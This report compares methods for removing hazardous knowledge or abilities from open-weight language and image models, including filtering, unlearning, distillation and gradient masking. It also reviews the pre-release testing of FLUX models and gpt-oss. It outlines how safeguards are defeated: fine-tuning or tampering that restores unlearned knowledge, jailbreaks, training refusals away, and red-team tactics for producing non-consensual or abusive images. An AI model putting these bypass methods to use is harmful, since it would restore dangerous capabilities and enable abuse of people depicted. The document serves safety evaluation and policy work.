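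The filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from expert-chosen papers. About 92 per cent of the web documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small fine-tuned language model checked whether the flagged documents actually dealt with the hazardous topics. This check was needed because, on a test set, the word list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant.

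The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the web documents and 9.4 per cent of the final mixture. The weak filter treated the web documents the same way, but applied the second stage to the final mixture and discarded 5 per cent of it.

Running both filtering stages on all the data adds only 0.83 per cent to the computation needed for training, if the developer is about to train a model anyway. If the model already exists, as Pellam's does, filtering requires training a replacement. Even for these fairly small models, one training run took about five days on 128 high-end processors.

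Several leading developers, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, now say that they filter hazardous material out of their training data. To verify such a claim, an outsider would need to know what the developer removed, how much, and how it checked the result. According to *Deep Ignorance*, none of the announcements it reviewed gave precise details on any of these points.

### What the filtered models still knew

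The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 four-choice questions about biology that is closely related to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. The test is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and three other language models all answered 405 of the questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers dropped those 405 questions. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side, and software checks which answer the model rates as most likely.

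| Training data | Multiple choice (%) | Options hidden (%) | General tests, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models scored about 25 per cent, the same as guessing, and their general abilities hardly changed. On multiple-choice questions, they scored nine or ten percentage points above chance. The options may still contain clues, or some relevant biology may have slipped past the filter, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

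### Putting the knowledge back

To test how long the filter's effect would last, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers the filter was built to catch. They made two passes through the collection, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models resisted throughout. The 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens often cited with this result are therefore the length of the test, which doesn't show how much more training the models would have withstood. Earlier published attacks of this kind had run for at most 3,000 steps.

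*Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very much. Anyone with the skill and equipment to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training material may be harder to get, since the WMDP paper reports that its datasets and questions cost over $200,000. This obstacle would hinder a would-be bioterrorist far more than someone who wants to train a model on Marlowe's photographs, which are free.

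The main alternative applied after training was circuit breaking, which trains small add-on layers so that hazardous text sends the model's internal activity in an unrelated direction, while ordinary text leaves it unchanged. On ordinary questions it did about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple choice. But when the researchers fine-tuned the protected models on Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, much as erased concepts returned in image models. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

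Filtering also has a weakness, because a filtered model can still use information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defences complement each other. An attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract defeated each defence, as well as the two combined.

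The researchers point out that a person who can find the hazardous document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That argument doesn't apply to images, because someone who uploads a photograph of Marlowe has her face but not the fake nude, which the model generates.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond factual knowledge. The same team tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered toxic and harmful text out of its training data. It resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and a prompt containing several examples of bad behaviour worked on it more often. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Adding documents full of false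 biology was meant to go further than filtering, but it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Circuit breaking is one of many unlearning methods for language models, and most of the others fail in the same way. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They made a language model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and asked it about the rest. Learning the date of one event does not reveal the date of another, so any accuracy above chance had to come from knowledge still in the weights.

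They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model,

with both accuracies measured on the facts left out of the retraining. For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods they tried. Even when they pushed one method so hard that it wrecked the model's other abilities, most of the facts came back.

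For invented birthdays, however, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35 per cent. A developer who tests an unlearning method on facts planted for the purpose can therefore greatly overestimate how well it works.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open-weight model, then attacked the resulting models with prompts and by tampering with their internals. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the original model and four of the methods. These scores are for the full test, so they aren't directly comparable with those from *Deep Ignorance*. The last column gives scores from 0 to 1 on a test of conversation.

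| Method | No attack (%) | Best prompt attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

With representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breaking, the best prompt raised the score by two points and tampering raised it by 40, so an auditor who could only send prompts would have found almost nothing wrong. Only TAR kept most of the knowledge from being recovered, but the resulting model could not easily produce fluent text. Che and colleagues found that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading methods.

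Newer work points to much the same conclusion. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) makes a model forget everything outside a chosen field, but fine-tuning on 400 examples of ordinary instructions and answers was enough to raise the success rate of attacks to about 40 per cent. The paper concludes that its method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them, and recommends it only for models that nobody will fine-tune afterwards, which excludes all open-weight models and some hosted ones.

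### Distilling the model after unlearning

If a model's weights still hold knowledge that no longer appears in its outputs, one way to remove that knowledge is distillation, which trains a new model with fresh weights (the student) to imitate the outputs of the existing one (the teacher). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this on small language models that knew both English and Korean, with the aim of removing the Korean.

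Researchers trained two student models to match the outputs of an ideal teacher, a model that had never seen Korean. One student already knew Korean, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly. When the researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean, the student that had once known the language relearned it much faster, while the other student was about as slow as the teacher. This is a problem for a release condition that relies on comparing outputs, because a model can behave almost exactly like one that never saw the data and still regain the capability much more easily.

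Nobody has such an ideal teacher in practice, so Lee and colleagues used a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Its hidden Korean mostly failed to reach the student. Training a student from scratch is expensive, however, and they therefore also tried damaging the existing weights without wiping them completely:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + αβ · random noise.

Setting α to 0 leaves the unlearned model unchanged, and setting both α and β to 1 replaces it with noise. The damaged model then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it regains at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the abilities it should keep. A higher α removes more of the hidden knowledge but makes this training take longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, used 60 to 80 per cent as much computation, and needed labels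 for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

The results were weaker on Gemma 2, a pretrained Google model with 2 billion parameters. The method still slowed the return of hazardous knowledge, but the model scored almost 5 per cent lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015 per cent of its original training data. A developer with the full data and a large computing budget might do better.

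### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Another approach leaves unwanted material in the training data but tries to control which part of the model stores the knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea for language models. During training, the method directed what a model learned from 20 words and word fragments about virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", into a small set of units that the developer could later delete. Deleting these units made the model clearly worse at predicting text on hazardous biology and only slightly worse at predicting other text.

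*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), which came mainly from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, refined this into selective gradient masking. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology changed only the reserved part. For a sample of articles on other subjects, the researchers switched the reserved part off so that the model learned to work without it. All remaining articles trained the whole network. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

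This design tolerates labelling mistakes better than ordinary filtering does. If a biology article slips through a filter, the model learns as much from it as it would have without filtering. With selective gradient masking, the reserved part of the model already specialises in biology, so an unlabelled biology article mostly changes that part too. Removing that part then removes most of what the model learned from the article. In a test with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model had learned about as much Spanish from that text as an ordinary model would from one million tokens.

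Removing biology in this way was as hard to reverse as filtering. Shilov and colleagues had to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens to restore a normal command of biology, the same number as for a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. It took 85 million tokens when the filter had removed biology alone, and 13 million after RMU, the post-hoc method in the table above. The method required about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general ability.

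The method also gives the developer two models from one training run, one with the reserved part and one without. Pellam could publish the model without it and offer the other to vetted customers. But the experiments used very small models and measured only how well they predicted text. Shilov and colleagues also expect their models, like filtered ones, to use hazardous information in a prompt.

### How large the advantage of filtering is

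In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the normal training data but set some aside for a different kind of training step. After every 50 normal steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a medical text, which made the model worse at predicting it. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, this raised the amount of medical text needed to restore normal performance from 0.1 million tokens with filtering alone to 2.1 million. Applying RMU to a filtered model raised it only to 0.15 million. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. The side effects were modest, although the model did somewhat worse than a filtered one on questions about biology and general subjects.

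Even with the twentyfold gain, recovery took only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the number used in training. The results for filtering alone are more puzzling, because Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model recovered after 0.1 million tokens, while those in *Deep Ignorance* were still resistant after 305 million. This must be partly because the two papers measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi count a model as restored once it predicts medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer specialist questions correctly. The models also differed in size, and the filters removed different material.

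Filtering's lead over post-hoc removal also varies. It was more than tenfold in *Deep Ignorance* and about sevenfold for Shilov and colleagues. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without the unwanted documents needed only 1.5 times as much fine-tuning to regain the capability as one treated with RMU. When the filter removed only individual tokens from documents, the ratio was 13. The gap between filtering and RMU widened as models grew, which favours filtering for the largest ones.

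Filtering works better than removal after training in all these experiments, but the margin ranges from small to large. A regulator could not apply a figure from one experiment, such as 300 million tokens, to another model or topic. The developer would have to run the attack on the model it wants to release.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI filtered training data on a large scale for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. A classifier scored how likely each picture was to be unsafe, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company left out everything that scored above 0.1. Users soon complained that the new model drew people badly and no longer imitated famous artists or celebrities. This was partly because Stability had also switched to a text encoder that responded differently to names, but the company acknowledged that the strict filter had thrown out many harmless pictures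 of people. Two weeks later it released version 2.1, which it made by raising the threshold to 0.98 and training version 2.0 further on the larger collection.

The strict filter did not keep nudity out either. In the test by Gandikota and colleagues, version 2.0 produced about three times as many flagged pictures as version 1.4 did after erasure with ESD-u. The comparison is rough because the two versions differ in other ways, but in this test a short edit after training reduced nudity in the model's default output more than the filter did. The test did not measure which would last longer under fine-tuning. A filter is easy to reverse when the missing pictures are plentiful. Stability did so by continuing to train the model with them, and anyone who had downloaded version 2.0 could have done the same.

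In *Pristine Models*, Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of quality from filtering in a controlled experiment. They took about a million photographs in 1,000 categories and treated 131 categories of dogs and related animals as permitted and the other 869 as unsafe. A model trained only on the permitted pictures drew the right animal 80 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a model trained on everything. Its pictures were noticeably less varied, scoring 0.57 on a measure of diversity, compared with 0.68 for the full model. Rajan and colleagues explain that forbidden pictures also contain useful information about light, camera angle and composition, which the filter discards. Real filters remove a much smaller share of the data, so the loss would normally be smaller too.

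The paper's method resembles selective gradient masking. A language model splits each caption in two, so that a picture of a rifle on a beach gets one caption for the rifle and another for a dark object on sand. A removable branch of the network learns from the first caption, and a shared branch learns from the second. After training, the developer deletes the removable branch. The full model produced a recognisable picture from the forbidden categories in 67 per cent of attempts, and the model left after deletion never did. The remaining model drew the right animal 81 per cent of the time and scored 0.70 for diversity.

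### Lawful concepts in unlawful combinations

Rajan and colleagues also showed a deeper limit of filtering in a toy experiment with handwritten digits. The training pictures showed the digits 0 to 4 only in thin strokes, and 5 to 9 in both thin and thick ones. The trained model could still draw a thick 4, which it had never seen. It had learned thickness from some pictures and the shape of a 4 from others, and it combined the two when prompted.

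The ability was the goal in that experiment, and it is much of what makes image models useful. But it also lets a model produce illegal images even if its training data contains none. Ordinary photographs of children are lawful, and in many countries so is adult pornography. A model trained on both may be able to combine them into child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Finding and deleting CSAM in the training data is necessary, but it doesn't prevent this combination.

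For that reason, the American child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human advise developers in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in training data, as well as removing known abuse material. The developer of a general image model will usually have to leave out the adult content, since a model trained without images of children could not illustrate a family holiday or a school book.

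That choice would help Marlowe too. Fake nudes combine a face with a naked body, and a model that has never learned to draw naked bodies has nothing to combine her face with, even if the user uploads her photograph. The choice would also protect people whom nobody thought to put on a list of names. But Pellam would lose life drawing and some medical illustration, and users could reverse the choice once they had the weights.

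The same difficulty is harder to solve with text. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, warn that a model may combine harmless pieces of information for a harmful purpose, and that removing those pieces could seriously harm legitimate uses. A developer can remove pornography from an image model and still have a good product, but removing all the chemistry and biology that might contribute to a weapon would leave a poor assistant for doctors and students.

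### Demands that arrive after training

Marlowe's complaint was about a model that already existed, as many demands for removal are. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, list data-protection law and copyright disputes among the reasons developers must remove things from finished models. Filtering the training data can only help with Pellam's next model. Methods that confine knowledge to a removable part have the same drawback, because a part reserved for nudity or weapons doesn't help with a complaint about one actor's face. Rajan and colleagues accept that developers will still need post-hoc removal for concepts they identify only after training.

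Pellam could therefore filter broad categories that it knows to be dangerous out of the data before training, and edit the finished model when an individual complains. Once the weights were public, the edit would give much weaker protection than the filtering. Distillation could strengthen the edit, but a company probably wouldn't pay for it for each new name.

| Method | Cost | When the developer chooses the target | Robustness to fine-tuning | Precision | Can it answer a later demand? |
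|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Under 1% extra computation in *Deep Ignorance*; a full training run if the model already exists | Before training | Strongest evidence, but the margin varies widely between experiments | Suits broad topics; discards harmless material and misses some of the target | Only in the next model |
| Filtering with suppression during training | One extra step for every 50 | Before training | Up to 20 times that of filtering alone, in models of up to a billion parameters | Some harm to neighbouring subjects | Only in the next model |
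| Confining knowledge to a removable part | About 5–6% extra computation for Shilov and colleagues | Before training | Similar to filtering in one small language model | Tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering | Only for topics reserved in advance |
| Unlearning followed by distillation | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting, in small models | After training | Close to filtering in small models; less clear in a larger one | Depends on the unlearning method; some loss of general ability | Yes, at high cost |
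| Post-hoc editing alone | Minutes to hours | After training | Weak; Che and colleagues undid leading methods in 16 steps | Can target a single name, with spillover to related concepts | Yes |

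## Two open-weight releases that were tested first: FLUX.1 Kontext and gpt-oss

Pellam would be following other developers in filtering its data, modifying its model and asking outsiders to look for capabilities that remained. Black Forest Labs, a start-up whose founders helped to create Stable Diffusion, did this in 2025 before it published an image editor called FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]. OpenAI did something similar in August of that year before it published gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Each company set its own condition for release, chose its outside testers and judged the results itself. The two companies tested for different things, which matters for anyone who wants to turn such tests into a rule.

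### FLUX.1 Kontext

FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] has 12 billion parameters and edits an existing picture according to a written instruction, such as "add a hat to the cat". It can carry a person's appearance from one picture to the next without fine-tuning. This helps illustrators, but it also lets a stranger supply Marlowe's face with a photograph, so erasing her name from the model would do little to protect her. Developers would instead need to remove any ability to undress people in uploaded pictures.

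The company describes how it tried to prevent this in the model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]*. Before training, it filtered several categories of "not safe for work" material out of the data. It also screened the data for the later stages of training against known CSAM with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet. Black Forest Labs had joined the charity in March 2025, which gave it access to specialised tools, according to IWF (2025). The company then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to inhibit "certain behaviors and concepts", so that it would resist producing CSAM or NCII from a text prompt or an uploaded photograph. The card doesn't explain how the fine-tuning worked, so it's unclear which of the erasure methods that academics have tested it most resembles.

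Meanwhile, outside testers examined 21 checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved during development. Some were of the open model, [dev], and others were of [pro], a version that Black Forest Labs offers only as a hosted service. The testers tried to generate CSAM and NCII from text alone and from text with an uploaded picture, and the company used their findings to improve the models. A final outside test covered the versions proposed for release. Black Forest Labs reports that both showed "very high resilience" to such requests, and that the open model was more resilient than similar open-weight models. On that basis it approved [pro] for hosted use and [dev] for download.

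The open model comes with a non-commercial licence. Users may sell the pictures they make, but they must either run filters or have a person review the output. Black Forest Labs may contact known deployers at random to check that they do. The supplied filter is separate software that, in the model card's sample code, checks each picture after the model generates it, so a user who leaves out those few lines gets the picture unchecked.

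Users must share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading the files from Black Forest Labs' official page, *FLUX.1-Kontext-dev*. Another company, Unsloth, has republished the unmodified weights on a page that requires neither. The same licence terms apply there, but Black Forest Labs no longer has a complete record of who has the model.

The card omits most of what an outsider would need to check the claim of resilience, including the names of the tester and the rival models, the number of prompts, the rule for counting a failure, and the failure rate of any model. The company also didn't publish the test set or the tester's full report. There is a good reason to withhold the prompts, since requests that nearly defeat the safeguards would help people who want to defeat them. That reason doesn't apply to the failure rate, and without it Marlowe couldn't learn from the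 card how often the released model undresses someone in a photograph.

It is also unclear whether the final test used new prompts. If the testers reused prompts that Black Forest Labs had already trained the model to resist, the result would overstate how well it resists new ones. The card also gives no pass mark, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

### FLUX.2 and the 2026 releases

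Black Forest Labs published much more about testing its next model family, FLUX.2. The largest open model in the family has 32 billion parameters and can combine several uploaded pictures, which gives a user more ways to assemble an abusive image. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* reports that this model's final outside test used about 2,800 prompts. A later article, Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), covers all five open-weight FLUX.2 models and about 3,800 prompts. It names the tester as Cinder, which examined early, intermediate and final checkpoints and ran the same tests on other companies' open models.

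Some of Cinder's text prompts were direct requests for forbidden pictures. Others hid the request in a harmless context, scrambled the spelling, replaced the forbidden thing with something that looks similar, or tried to build the picture from individually harmless features. When the testers supplied photographs, they asked the model to undress a person, make an adult look younger, splice people together or merge several pictures into an abusive scene. Pellam's thousand prompts, all containing Marlowe's name, were all direct requests.

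Human labellers judged the results. They classed a picture as potential NCII by considering, among other factors, whether it showed someone undressed who was still identifiable from the prompt, the uploaded picture or general knowledge. A picture can't show whether someone consented, but this criterion largely avoids that problem because it counts an identifiable undressed person as a possible failure whether or not that person agreed. The labellers also recorded how the model had avoided a bad result, for instance by ignoring the request, cropping the picture or covering part of it. Black Forest Labs used those notes to adjust its fine-tuning.

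The company reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including ones developed or funded by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Its fine-tuning after training reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier checkpoints. The small [klein] models, which the company expects people to run most widely on their own machines, had the fewest vulnerabilities.

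The published chart shows each model's failure rate only as a share of the rate for the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If the worst model fails on 40 per cent of hostile prompts, a model with a tenth as many failures would still produce 40 abusive pictures per thousand attempts. If the worst model fails on 2 per cent, the same ratio means two per thousand. The absolute rate matters a great deal because a person who wants one such picture of Marlowe can try a thousand times in an evening. The comparison is also uneven, because Cinder tested photo-editing models on both kinds of attack and the others on only one.

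Black Forest Labs adds that ordinary moderation during use could remove nearly all the remaining failures. That is plausible when a business runs the model on its own website, but not when someone runs it at home and wants the outputs that count as failures.

The company acknowledges that the tests also could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning or LoRA adaptors, although it expects its models to be harder to convert than others. Filtering nudity out of the training data may well make this conversion harder, given how filtered language models behaved in *Deep Ignorance*. But the image models that Suriyakumar and colleagues tested regained erased content after fine-tuning on harmless pictures. Black Forest Labs encourages people to fine-tune its own models, and recommends one of the small versions for that purpose in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*.

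That version also has the loosest licence, Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use and modification. Black Forest Labs only encourages its deployers to use filters. The larger, 9-billion-parameter [klein] models have a non-commercial licence that requires filters or manual review. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require businesses that pay to run the [dev] models themselves to filter content or check outputs. The 4-billion-parameter base model fits on a consumer graphics card, and its download page recorded about 229,000 downloads in a month. Its licence doesn't require filters, so Black Forest Labs relies more heavily on its changes to the weights for this model than for the others.

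Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes the company's newest open-weight image model, released in October 2026. The model accepts up to ten reference pictures and runs on graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. It includes a base version built for fine-tuning, and tools for making LoRA adaptors were available from the first day. Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's terms, which let individuals and companies with annual revenue below $5 million use the model commercially for free. Cinder tested the model before release, and Black Forest Labs states that it had "substantially fewer vulnerabilities" than other popular open models. This time the announcement contains no figures from the testing, even relative ones.

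In December 2026 the company followed it with a faster model, which it offers through its website and API, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026). Companies can also license FLUX weights to fine-tune and run on their own machines. Licensing falls between hosting a model and publishing its weights openly, because customers hold the weights but the developer knows who they are and can enforce a contract against them.

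### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

gpt-oss comes in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence and a short usage policy. The models handle only text. OpenAI filtered harmful material out of their training data, particularly hazardous biology, by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. After pre-training it taught the models to refuse dangerous requests.

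The released models refuse quite reliably. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, on a standard set of forbidden requests, at least 96.7 per cent of the larger model's answers in every category complied with OpenAI's content policy. When testers wrapped requests in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusals, the share was between 97.9 and 99.3 per cent. The model did less well in longer, more realistic conversations, where the share ranged from 69 per cent on requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing to 97 per cent on sexual content involving minors.

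OpenAI didn't base its decision on those scores, because anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this itself. After some further training, the larger model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. They were imitating an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could improve an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They did not release the modified models.

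The company's threshold came from its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, but that was a hosted product, which the company could protect with monitoring and filters. The researchers tested whether a hostile owner could push gpt-oss to the same level without those protections. They mainly compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, and also with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

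In biology, the modified model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It exceeded a rough expert score of 20 per cent on long written questions about creating biological threats, where the released version's refusals had given it a score of zero. It had more difficulty with practical laboratory work. On finding errors in published procedures, every model tested scored below the median human expert's 42 per cent. On a new set of errors from experts' own unpublished procedures, none reached 36.4 per cent, the threshold for the top fifth of experts. Wallace and colleagues found that the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge but lower on their other biology tests.

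The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity, since the released model had not been refusing these tasks and its mistakes were mostly general ones, such as poor use of time and tools. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the modified model scored three percentage points below o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without help. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the modified model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but one trying to enter a live system unnoticed would probably be detected.

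OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. The company then published the weights.

As well as applying the filters, OpenAI had roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. To look for an effect, Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted model that had not had this reduction, to stop refusing. The two then did about equally well on biology. A developer can therefore truthfully announce that it reduced hazardous training data even when the reduction had no measurable effect. This result doesn't contradict the large effect in *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter discarded nearly every relevant document, because halving the text on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it.

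Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents the filters had removed. They did not try this attack, which *Deep Ignorance* used and which is the most direct way to find out how much protection a filter gives.

### The outside reviewers

OpenAI asked three outside parties to examine its method: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems; SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and a one-hour question session with the researchers. SecureBio also tested the modified model and found that it generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable and thorough than o3.

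The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as highly urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones. It added training data on laboratory errors, built the new test from unpublished procedures, updated an old virology test, and stated more clearly what resources it assumed an attacker would have. It also tried a stronger set-up for the hacking tests, in which the model generates several possible next steps and picks the best.

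OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. The first was to use that kind of set-up in every test, which OpenAI thought would add little. The second was to calculate what an attacker could achieve by using a closed model and switching to an open one whenever the closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless test questions, so the calculation would reveal little about malicious tasks. The third was to drop the test on published laboratory procedures from the criteria for High, because it is an imperfect representation of real laboratory problems. OpenAI kept the test because it considered it a unique source of evidence.

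The third refusal deserves some suspicion because every model scored below the experts on the disputed test, so keeping it supported the conclusion that gpt-oss was not High. But gpt-oss also fell short on the newer test, which was built from unpublished procedures, so the conclusion didn't depend on the disputed one. The card doesn't describe the eight less urgent recommendations that OpenAI set aside, and it includes the reviewers' views only as summarized by OpenAI.

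OpenAI's process was more open than the one for FLUX.1 Kontext, where even the tester is unnamed. Still, OpenAI made the decisions after hearing the reviewers' advice, and the arrangement gave the reviewers no power to delay the release.

### Resisting misuse and surviving modification

Black Forest Labs tested whether FLUX.1 Kontext would resist misuse as released. OpenAI tested this for gpt-oss too, but its release decision depended on how capable a modified copy could become.

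| | FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] | FLUX.2 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at issue | Producing NCII or CSAM | Producing NCII or CSAM | Serious help with biological threats or cyberattacks |
| Version that decided the release | As shipped | As shipped | Fine-tuned for maximum capability |
| Threshold | None published | None published | Below "High" in OpenAI's framework |
| Comparison | Unnamed open-weight models | Named open-weight models | o3 and three named open-weight models |
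| Outside role | Unnamed testers | Tests by Cinder | Tests by SecureBio; advice on method from three reviewers |
| Published results | None in figures | Relative failure rates | Scores on individual tests |

The answers can differ widely for the same model. gpt-oss resisted about 98 per cent of jailbreaks on requests for help with non-violent crime, but OpenAI's further training removed almost all of its resistance. A regulator who saw only the jailbreak score would not know that the publicly released model could be changed in this way.

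Neither approach proves that a capability is gone. Cinder's tests measured suppression under hostile prompting. OpenAI's tests showed that gpt-oss wasn't good enough at dangerous tasks to reach the company's High capability threshold. That result reflects the state of the technology in 2025 and owes little to anything OpenAI removed, so a model with no filtering could also have passed. Wallace and colleagues expect passing to become harder, since even small open models may reach High if progress continues. Once a model is capable enough to fail, its developer will have to remove the dangerous capability permanently or keep the weights private.

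For intimate images, the result of a worst-case test is fairly predictable. An open model that draws people well has already learned most of what it needs, and someone with a collection of nude photographs can probably teach it the rest. A rule that no modified copy may produce NCII might therefore prevent the release of any good open image model. It would be more useful to measure how much data, skill and money the modification takes. Black Forest Labs claims to have increased these requirements, and it could test that claim with lawful adult images, which would avoid the legal limits on making CSAM.

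The harms also differ in who causes them. A biological attack needs only one capable and determined group, so the modified copy is the right thing to test. Much of the harm from fake nudes comes from people with little skill who use whatever tool is easiest, so a model that resists ordinary attempts would stop many of them. That protection weakens once one skilled person shares a LoRA adaptor that restores the ability, because everyone else can then download it. Black Forest Labs counts on sites such as Hugging Face and CivitAI to remove such files, so part of its safety argument depends on companies it doesn't control.

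### Comparing a model with what people can already get

Both companies also defended their releases by pointing to models that anyone could already download. They argued that if an attacker already has an equally useful model, publishing another adds little danger and still brings the benefits of openness. OpenAI gave this argument more weight for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it could not withdraw the weights or add safeguards afterwards. It found that on most biology tests an existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The researchers did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do and, if anything, overstated the risk that gpt-oss added.

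The argument is reasonable for a single release, since it would be odd to forbid a model whose dangerous abilities are already free to download. But the result depends on what other companies have published by then. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open rival, and SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work. OpenAI compared them with gpt-oss itself, found them competitive, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field, although the model had not become any safer in the meantime.

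Small gains can also add up. If experts consider a three-point gain over the best open model insignificant, ten developers in turn could each publish a model three points better than the last. Each model would pass the comparison, but the tenth would be 30 points more capable than the original open model. Wallace and colleagues warn of this danger and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold was an absolute limit, so the comparison alone could not have justified a release.

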